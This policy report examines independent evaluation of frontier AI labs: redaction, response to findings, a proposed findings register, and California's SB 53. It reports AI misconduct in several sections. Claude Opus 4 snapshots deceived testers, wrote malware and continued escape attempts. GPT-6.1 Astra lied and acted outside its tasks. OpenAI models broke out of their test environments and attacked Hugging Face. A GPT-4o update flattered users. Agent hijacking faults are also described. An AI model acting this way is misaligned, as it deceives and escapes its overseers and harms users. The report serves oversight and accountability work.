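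METR had already tried dividing control this way with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the Frontier Risk Report, it wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy and not for approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

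METR called this "a meaningful improvement" on earlier agreements under which it had to submit some reports for approval. Its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, for example, included a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text.

| Evaluation | The company's power over publication | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI had to approve the report | OpenAI had this power |
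| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Each company could withhold its non-public information or leave silently | The companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the report | The work was not robust formal oversight |
| Research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Anthropic had removed most of the most informative evidence |

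In the first exercise of 2026, OpenAI accepted a report that did not need its approval. A few months later, it required approval of the report on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the terms did not steadily improve.

Companies could withdraw from the Frontier Risk Report without the public being told, which is a serious weakness. METR named the four companies that took part, but readers cannot rule out that a fifth joined and left after seeing what METR had found. A commenter on METR's announcement wrote that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This may be less true now that the White House accord's signatories have promised to hire an evaluator.

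### Redaction statements

The Frontier Risk Report began with a statement about whether redactions had affected its conclusions. METR has since published a general transparency policy, under which it keeps the right to disclose whether a company redacted anything and whether any finding depends significantly on the missing information.

A statement that important material was redacted helps because readers otherwise cannot tell which reports are missing something important. Suppose 10 of every 100 evaluations produce an alarming finding, and companies redact all 10. To protect trade secrets, they also redact important but harmless material from 18 of the other 90. Without redaction statements, readers cannot tell the 100 reports apart, and each has a 10% chance of missing an alarming finding. If evaluators flag every important redaction, 28 reports are flagged. The chance that an alarming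 finding was redacted is then about 36% for those reports and zero for the rest.

This also gives companies a reason to redact less, since a warning makes readers suspicious. But the benefit depends on the evaluators' judgment. If they failed to flag half of the alarming redactions, five of the 77 reports without a warning (about 6%) would hide something alarming.

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgment was subjective. The companies removed several interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and METR did not mention them individually. Another evaluator might have flagged more redactions.

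A redaction statement also usually covers only what the company removed from a draft, and a company can leave the same information out from the beginning. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report contained no specific redactions that the company asked METR to comment on. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that outsiders could not examine. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to exclude this evidence. A more useful statement would list the important evidence that readers cannot see, whether the company removed it from a draft or never included it.

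### An assessment with most of its evidence removed

For its November assessment, METR spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company provided internal training data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with its staff, but it could decline individual requests. METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the speedup.

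Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the missing material included analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

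Readers can still check part of the argument, because the public evidence includes a combined score from many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, that score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflected only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Someone relying on the benchmark scores alone could therefore reasonably believe that progress had barely accelerated. METR also based its conclusion on evidence the public cannot see, and Brinsa reports that it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

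AP (2026) simplified the conclusion, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier.

METR published an unwelcome conclusion even though Anthropic had the right to redact evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

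People who want strong scrutiny disagree about whether such an assessment is good enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers cannot develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Readers can trust a financial auditor's verdict without seeing every invoice partly because auditors follow established rules. AI risk evaluators have few such rules, so other experts need to see the evidence to challenge their verdicts.

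Mowshowitz would also have liked fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if Anthropic would not have allowed the report without them. If METR had insisted on publishing everything it saw, Anthropic might have shown it much less, and the public would then have had an unredacted report based on weaker evidence.

Most of the public record on redaction concerns Anthropic because METR has reviewed its work so often. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. A company that never allows such a review has no redactions to criticise, but that is not evidence that it is more open than Anthropic.

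### Standards that make gaps visible

A redaction statement discloses a gap only if the evaluator decides it is worth mentioning. A reporting standard requires every report to cover the same points, so readers can more easily notice when one is missing.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators disclose six kinds of context. Most of the existing reports it examined omitted important information, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level of access to the model. METR's November assessment provides much of this context.

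| Context on an audit card | The November assessment |
|---|---|
| Who did the evaluation | METR, which takes no money from AI companies but uses free access to their models |
| Scope | How much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic |
| Methods | Analysis of internal data, interviews and the team's own judgment |
| Access | Extensive internal data, but no direct testing of unreleased models |
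| Integrity of the process | METR controlled its conclusions, and Anthropic could decline requests and redact information |
| Review of the work | Outsiders can check the public evidence, but not most of the evidence METR found most informative |

STREAM, a standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), deals with the tests themselves. It began with chemical and biological evaluations, and sets out what a company should report about them in six areas:

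- how the test relates to a real threat
- how the testers built and graded it
- what they did to get the model's best performance
- how well the model did
- how well people or other comparison groups did
- how the company interpreted the results

Suppose a company reports that its model scored 60% on a test of laboratory problem-solving and concludes that the model is safe. That score is somewhat reassuring if experts average 90%, but alarming if they average 40%. A reader who knows that the report should include the experts' score will notice if the company has left it out.

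Neither standard can force a company to disclose the missing information. A report could describe its context perfectly and still omit the most important evidence, as the November assessment shows. A company could also answer every checklist item vaguely or selectively, unless someone with access to the underlying records checked the answers.

### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

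The first reason is strongest for details that someone could use directly, such as a biological protocol or working attack code. Evaluators can often leave out these details and still report the conclusion, for example that a model gave a novice as much help as an expert would have. Some details become less dangerous over time. Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a software flaw before publishing it, and evaluators could do the same with a weakness in a model's filters.

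Trade secrets are harder for outsiders to assess, but evaluators can check whether a company's stated reasons are plausible. METR (2026) examined five redactions in Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought disclosing any of the five passages would have harmed the company without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It had small objections to two labels: it considered one passage commercially sensitive but not intellectual property, and it would have described the safety redaction as also protecting operational security. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, METR (2025) likewise found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked.

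The redactions in November were much more extensive. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Keeping that information secret protects Anthropic's lead, and it also protects the public if the information would help competitors build dangerous models sooner. Outsiders cannot tell which concern mattered more to Anthropic.

Protecting a company's reputation is a much weaker reason for redaction. A company may have good grounds to redact information that attackers or competitors could use, but not information that would only make customers, investors or regulators think less of it. Anthropic's miscounted survey response, for example, was embarrassing but of no use to an attacker or competitor. An agreement that lets a company redact any non-public information, as Anthropic's did, allows both kinds of redaction. Anthropic could have removed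 the facts supporting a criticism, even though METR controlled its own conclusions.

### Who could settle a dispute

Unless a law requires publication, the company usually has the final say over what counts as confidential. An evaluator that disagrees can say so publicly if its agreement allows this and it is willing to risk losing access. METR did this in a limited way when it disclosed how much evidence was missing from the November assessment.

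Legislators could examine the missing evidence on the public's behalf. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions and request the full report. The company refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote on its behalf in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the information was highly commercially sensitive, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

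Byrne (2026) replied that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping the material from the public, but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would make a request like Byrne's legally binding.

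Byrne's proposal deals with most of the concern about competitors, although each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. The committee would probably need technical advisers to judge the evidence. It could then tell the public whether the redacted material supported METR's conclusions without revealing it.

A government testing body such as UK AISI or CAISI would have more of the necessary expertise. But both need companies' cooperation to access unreleased models, and the US government has kept its testing framework secret.

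The company and the evaluator could instead name an independent arbitrator before the work begins. Casper and colleagues proposed something similar for disputes over access. The arbitrator would read a disputed passage in confidence and decide whether publishing it would cause real harm, and whether a less specific description would avoid that harm.

The rules would also have to specify what happens while a dispute is unresolved. If the evaluator had to wait for a decision, a company could delay an unwelcome report until after a model's release by contesting every passage. It would be better to let the evaluator publish immediately with the disputed passages removed and marked, then restore them if the arbitrator ruled in its favour. Removing them in the meantime would protect real secrets, which cannot be made confidential again once published.

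## What companies change after a finding

An evaluator's report usually does not oblige a company to act. The company decides how serious the problem is and what to change.

| Response | Documented case | Who found the problem | When the company acted | Did the finder test again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a fault | ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | CAISI | Within one business day | OpenAI did not say |
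| Add safeguards | OpenAI's filters against biological misuse, 2025 | UK AISI | Over about three months | Yes, repeatedly |
| Retrain | Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Apollo Research and Anthropic | Before release | Apollo did not, but Anthropic did |
| Restrict access | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic and UK AISI | At release | There was no repair to test |
| Cancel a release | GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI | Weeks before the planned launch | There was no repair to test |
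| Withdraw a release | GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI's testers, then users | Within days of release | OpenAI restored an older version |
| Publish and change little | Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Anthropic | Very late in training | Yes, and the problem largely remained |

### Patching a fault

A patch is often the quickest response because it may change only the software around a model. In July 2025, CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks for a user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new faults. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the faults within one business day of hearing about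 them.

CAISI had early access to the product but did this testing after the product's release, so customers were already exposed. It initially thought OpenAI's other protections made the faults useless to attackers, and discovered otherwise only through further analysis. A team with a few days to test before a launch might have stopped at the first conclusion.

OpenAI did not say whether CAISI repeated the attack after the fix. A patch can stop one attack but leave a close variant working, so the speed of a repair is weak evidence of its quality.

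### Adding safeguards

UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. It tried to get past prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI tried again. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change its products, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to train its filters further. OpenAI did not say it had fixed every problem.

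By the end, attacks that worked across many requests required sophisticated techniques, and developing one would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account. According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before. UK AISI also had advantages that criminals lack, such as access to the reasoning text of the models that monitored for misuse, and some of its attacks would have been much harder to develop without them.

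Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on the same day as OpenAI's account, describes similar work on the company's filters. It gives five examples of weaknesses that government testers found, some of them after release. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but in one case it restructured its safeguards because patching that attack would not have fixed the underlying weakness. Anthropic did not say how many findings there were in total or how long the fixes took, so outsiders cannot compare its record with OpenAI's.

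### Retraining

If a problem comes from how the model behaves, a company may have to retrain it. Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and sometimes kept up a deception when questioned. In some tests the snapshot tried to write self-spreading malware or leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot, even inside the company.

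Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 states that the company had already observed much the same behaviour. Anthropic attributed most of Apollo's results to the snapshot's willingness to obey harmful instructions in a system prompt. While investigating, it found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with such prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other changes, because it did not think the omission was the only cause. In tests that asked the model to help sell sham medical products, early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

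Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model. It used similar scenarios of its own to conclude that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. In a discussion of *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant called it "a strange choice" not to bring Apollo back, but thought companies that neither admit such risks nor try to reduce them were far worse. Anthropic published a damaging assessment that it could have kept private. But running Apollo's tests again was the most direct way to find out whether retraining had fixed what Apollo saw, and without those results readers have only Anthropic's judgment of whether it did.

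Retraining can also leave a problem partly unfixed. Another early snapshot sometimes referred to a fictional chicken company as if it were involved in the model's training. The company came from a published experiment on deceptive AI, and about 150,000 transcripts from that experiment had ended up in the training data. Anthropic trained the model to respond normally to the experiment's prompts, which removed most of the behaviour.

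### Restricting who gets the model

Retraining is less useful when the problem is the model's skill, because the ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and the people who repair software. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. UK AISI tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Anthropic had its own evidence of the model's hacking skills, so it might have restricted the model even without UK AISI's results.

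A restricted release can give software companies time to repair flaws before attackers get a similar tool. In this case they had little time, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI found it about as capable as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also completed the simulated attack, though the network had no active defences. Attackers using the public version would still have had to get past OpenAI's safeguards.

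OpenAI relied on stronger safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. Its safety framework classifies a model's hacking skills as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and that it had expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls accordingly. It released the model in September. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that independent tests found gaps in monitoring and cases where the model went beyond its assigned task.

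### Cancelling or withdrawing a model

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. In internal tests, it had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report.

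OpenAI's decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a planned release because of a safety finding, even one that only its own staff have seen. But OpenAI was under unusually heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and it might have decided differently with less scrutiny. No outside body had set the standard that the model failed to meet.

A company can also withdraw a model after release if the model runs on the company's own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger or impulsive plans. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

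Some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although none had identified sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The automated tests it did run looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted these results over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call" in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

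By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause the behaviour, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies.

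OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression. It also promised to announce its updates, and the public can check whether it does. But the public normally learns about testers' doubts only if OpenAI discloses them, so it cannot easily check whether OpenAI blocks releases because of them.

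### Publishing a problem and leaving it

A company may decide that a problem is not serious enough to delay a release. Anthropic found that if Claude Opus 4 believed it had already begun escaping from the company's servers, it would usually continue. Ordinary training did little to discourage this, and Anthropic added specific countermeasures only very late, so the behaviour was "still largely present in the final model".

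Anthropic gave two reasons for not considering this an immediate threat. It believed its security was good enough to stop a model of that ability from escaping, and its tests showed that the model generally avoided trying. Outside evaluators could test the model's behaviour if they had access to the model, but they would need access inside the company to examine its defences.

A company can reasonably leave a problem in place if other protections cover it or if a repair would cause worse problems. If the company publishes its reasons, other people can at least challenge them and customers can take precautions. For example, Anthropic warned customers to be careful about telling its model to take initiative, because the model might lock users out of systems or email the authorities if those users appeared to be doing something seriously wrong.

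### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Sometimes a company receives a warning and neither publishes it nor acts on it in time. Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned senior executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures as a result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which republished part of the New York Times story.

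OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company was committed to safety, took every report and concern seriously, and had internal channels for raising them. He acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. His response appears in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story.

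The Times relied on emails it had seen and on employees who were not authorised to speak publicly. The emails do not prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. But OpenAI's own investigation also found missed opportunities. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation continue.

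OpenAI made larger changes after the attack:

- In August, it paused some training, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).
- Also in August, a senior executive reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, as a source told Reuters in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).
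- By late September, it was monitoring all training runs, had dropped the testing procedures behind the incidents, and had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety, its chief research officer said in an interview summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026).

On the day of that interview, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had again reached the public internet without permission, the first such incident since it took preventive measures.

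OpenAI repaired the faults CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in a day, probably with little delay to its schedule. The employees, by contrast, were asking for more careful monitoring, which could have delayed a release. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Delay may not be the only reason for the difference, since independent security researchers also told the Times that OpenAI initially disregarded their reports of flaws exposing employees' messages and users' chats. OpenAI says it acts promptly on such reports.

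### The problem of attribution

Most of what the public knows about repairs comes from the companies that made them. OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with government testers in September 2025. When they did, UK AISI published *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which contains no findings and refers readers to the two companies' posts. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, did the same. The government bodies publicly endorsed the collaboration, but the companies chose which examples to describe.

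Selected examples do not show how often a company fixes the problems evaluators find. If two companies each describe 12 repairs, their public accounts could look identical even if one fixed 80% of 15 findings and the other fixed 10% of 120. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems, but the public does not know how many problems it found in them or how many remain.

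The Belfer Center counted only publicly credited responses, which leaves out any repair that a company made quietly or without crediting the evaluator. The true repair rate could therefore be well above the 14% that the public record supports.

Even when a repair is public, the finding may not have caused it. The evidence that it did is fairly strong for CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, because OpenAI described the faults as new and fixed them a day after learning about them. The evidence is much weaker for Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic had already seen similar behaviour and might have made the same changes if it had never hired Apollo. The advice may still have made Anthropic treat the problem more urgently, but only people inside the company could know whether it did.

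OpenAI's security overhaul in August 2026 had at least two possible causes. Some employees had complained about security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022, but by August the company also faced the consequences of a major attack by its own models. We therefore can't tell from the overhaul whether internal warnings work or whether only a public disaster leads to change.

Recording what a company knew and planned before an evaluator reported to it would provide better evidence. If the company had already scheduled a repair, the evaluator might deserve credit for confirming the problem but not for the repair. A dated record would also prevent a company from claiming afterwards that it had known all along.

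### A findings register

A findings register would list every significant problem that evaluators report and what the company did about it. Most of this information already exists in companies' and evaluators' private records, but much of it is missing from the public record, as the case of ChatGPT Agent shows.

| Entry in the register | What the public knows about the ChatGPT Agent faults |
|---|---|
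| Finding | Two faults could let an attacker control systems available to the agent |
| Finder and date | CAISI, from testing in July 2025 |
| Severity | No published rating, but the attack worked about half the time |
| Company's prior knowledge | Probably none, since OpenAI called the faults new |
| Response | OpenAI fixed both |
| Deadline | None published, but the repair took one business day |
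| Retest result | Unknown |

The software industry offers a partial precedent in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue where many software flaws receive a number so that users can look them up. OpenAI has a policy for assigning these numbers and aims to acknowledge reports within three business days. But the policy excludes problems with a model's behaviour, including ways to get past its refusals, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate channels. The ChatGPT Agent faults might qualify for a number, but most of UK AISI's reports on biological safeguards probably would not, nor would Apollo's findings about deception.

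#### Deadlines and responses

Deadlines should depend on how severe the problem is and what kind of repair it needs. A company can often patch a product in days, but retraining may take weeks, so the release may be the sensible deadline for an unreleased model. The company should also be able to decline a repair if it gives a reason, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4's escape attempts. Otherwise companies might make superficial changes just to close an entry.

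The company and the evaluator will sometimes disagree about severity. OpenAI might have rated the faults CAISI found as minor when CAISI itself still believed nobody could exploit them. The register could show both ratings with their dates and let either side revise its own rating.

#### Retests

Whoever found the problem should do the retest if possible, since they know it best and did not make the repair. They should also try variants of the original attack, because a company could train its filters to recognise the exact examples in the report.

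A retest also needs enough attempts. Suppose a repair reduces an attack's success rate from 50% to 5%. An evaluator who tries the attack ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes and could wrongly conclude that the repair is complete. The evaluator would need 59 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The register should therefore record the number of attempts as well as the result.

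#### Secrecy and incentives

A public register that described unrepaired faults would help attackers. The register could publish only each entry's date, severity and status immediately, and add a description once the company had fixed the problem or enough time had passed. For the most dangerous findings, such as those about biological weapons, the technical details could stay secret permanently.

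Companies could reasonably object that a register would put open companies at a disadvantage. A company that invited ten evaluators would probably have more entries than one that invited none, and journalists might report that its models were less safe. Listing every evaluation, including those that found nothing, would make the comparison fairer and show which companies allowed little testing. Some companies might still invite fewer evaluators or give them less access, which would be a real drawback while testing remains voluntary.

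How much people could trust the register would also depend on who keeps it. A company could omit findings from its own register, and an evaluator would need the company's permission to publish confidential ones. A government body such as UK AISI could collect entries from both companies and evaluators and notice when they did not match. But like other evaluators, it would have reason to avoid offending companies that can refuse it access to their next models.

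## What the laws in force require companies to disclose

The law now requires companies to make some disclosures. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) does so at the start of that year too. The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with it.

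| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main safety duties | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ calculations and revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Providers of models trained on more than 10²⁵ calculations, whatever their revenue |
| Main documents | A public framework, and a public report with each new model | A public framework | A framework and a report on each model, both for the EU's AI Office |
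| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", which the code translates into 2 to 15 days |
| Who receives incident reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

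### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA archive's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold could become outdated, because better training methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer calculations. The state's Department of Technology must therefore recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

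SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it identifies and responds to dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. The framework deals only with catastrophic risks, which the law defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

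When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. The developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use, but it must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses.

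The company also decides most of what these documents contain, because it chooses the tests and sets the thresholds. It must describe its approach to outside assessment, but SB 53 does not require it to hire an assessor, provide a particular version of the model or allow a minimum number of days for testing.

Under SB 53, a company can redact its published documents only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. These explanations resemble METR's redaction statements, except that the company writes them. SB 53 doesn't require any official to routinely compare the redacted and full versions, although having the full text on file would help an investigator who later obtained it.

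Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for fines, which apply only to large developers and depend on how serious the violation is. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

#### Whistleblowers

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the reporting employee each month, and share the reports each quarter with directors and officers, except those accused in them.

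These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and left out freelancers and temporary workers. Employees without these responsibilities are still protected by California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation to the government, but they have less protection if they report a danger that breaks no law.

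SB 53 could have protected the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring only if safety was part of their job and the danger was serious enough. It does not protect employees who take such a warning to a newspaper.

### Turning a promise into a duty

SB 53 makes a large developer's framework legally binding, so the attorney general has to show only that the company didn't follow it. Under consumer-protection law, an enforcer usually has to show that a company's promise misled people. SB 53 has an exception for false statements about compliance that were reasonable and made in good faith, but no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

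This gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company that makes a more careful commitment takes on more legal risk. Suppose a company writes that two outside evaluators will have the final model for at least 20 business days before every release. It breaks the law if it gives them 19. A company that writes only that it will "seek external input where appropriate" could skip outside testing altogether and still argue that it had complied.

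A company can also rewrite its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one or anyone to accept the justification. A company could argue that the law lets it act on a changed rule before telling the public.

Some pressures discourage vague frameworks. A framework with no thresholds would not cover the ten required topics. Customers and employees can compare a vague framework with a competitor's, and a company that replaces a precise promise with a weaker one has to do so in public. These pressures are probably enough to prevent an empty framework, but a company could still leave out the dates and numbers that make a breach easy to prove.

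In February 2026 a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputed, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). The watchdog could not settle the dispute by asking a court to fine OpenAI, because only the attorney general can bring such a case under SB 53.

### Why California trusts companies to write the rules

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047, which would have required audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and convened a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), proposed a "trust but verify" approach. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53, which was meant to implement the report, as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

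The fullest defence of the approach is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait for better evidence. SB 53 is supposed to produce that evidence. Companies have much of the expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, while the government checks what they claim. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports.

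So far, SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they disclose. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law does not give it the power to test a model or inspect a company's records. The attorney general can investigate, though usually only after something has gone wrong. At a hearing in August 2026, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

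Singer and colleagues present SB 53 as a first step. They say California still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The level of detail matters most for enforcement, because if officials accept general language in the first frameworks, they will find it harder to demand dates and numbers later.

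### New York and Illinois

Before signing New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The act now applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with the usual 15 days in California.

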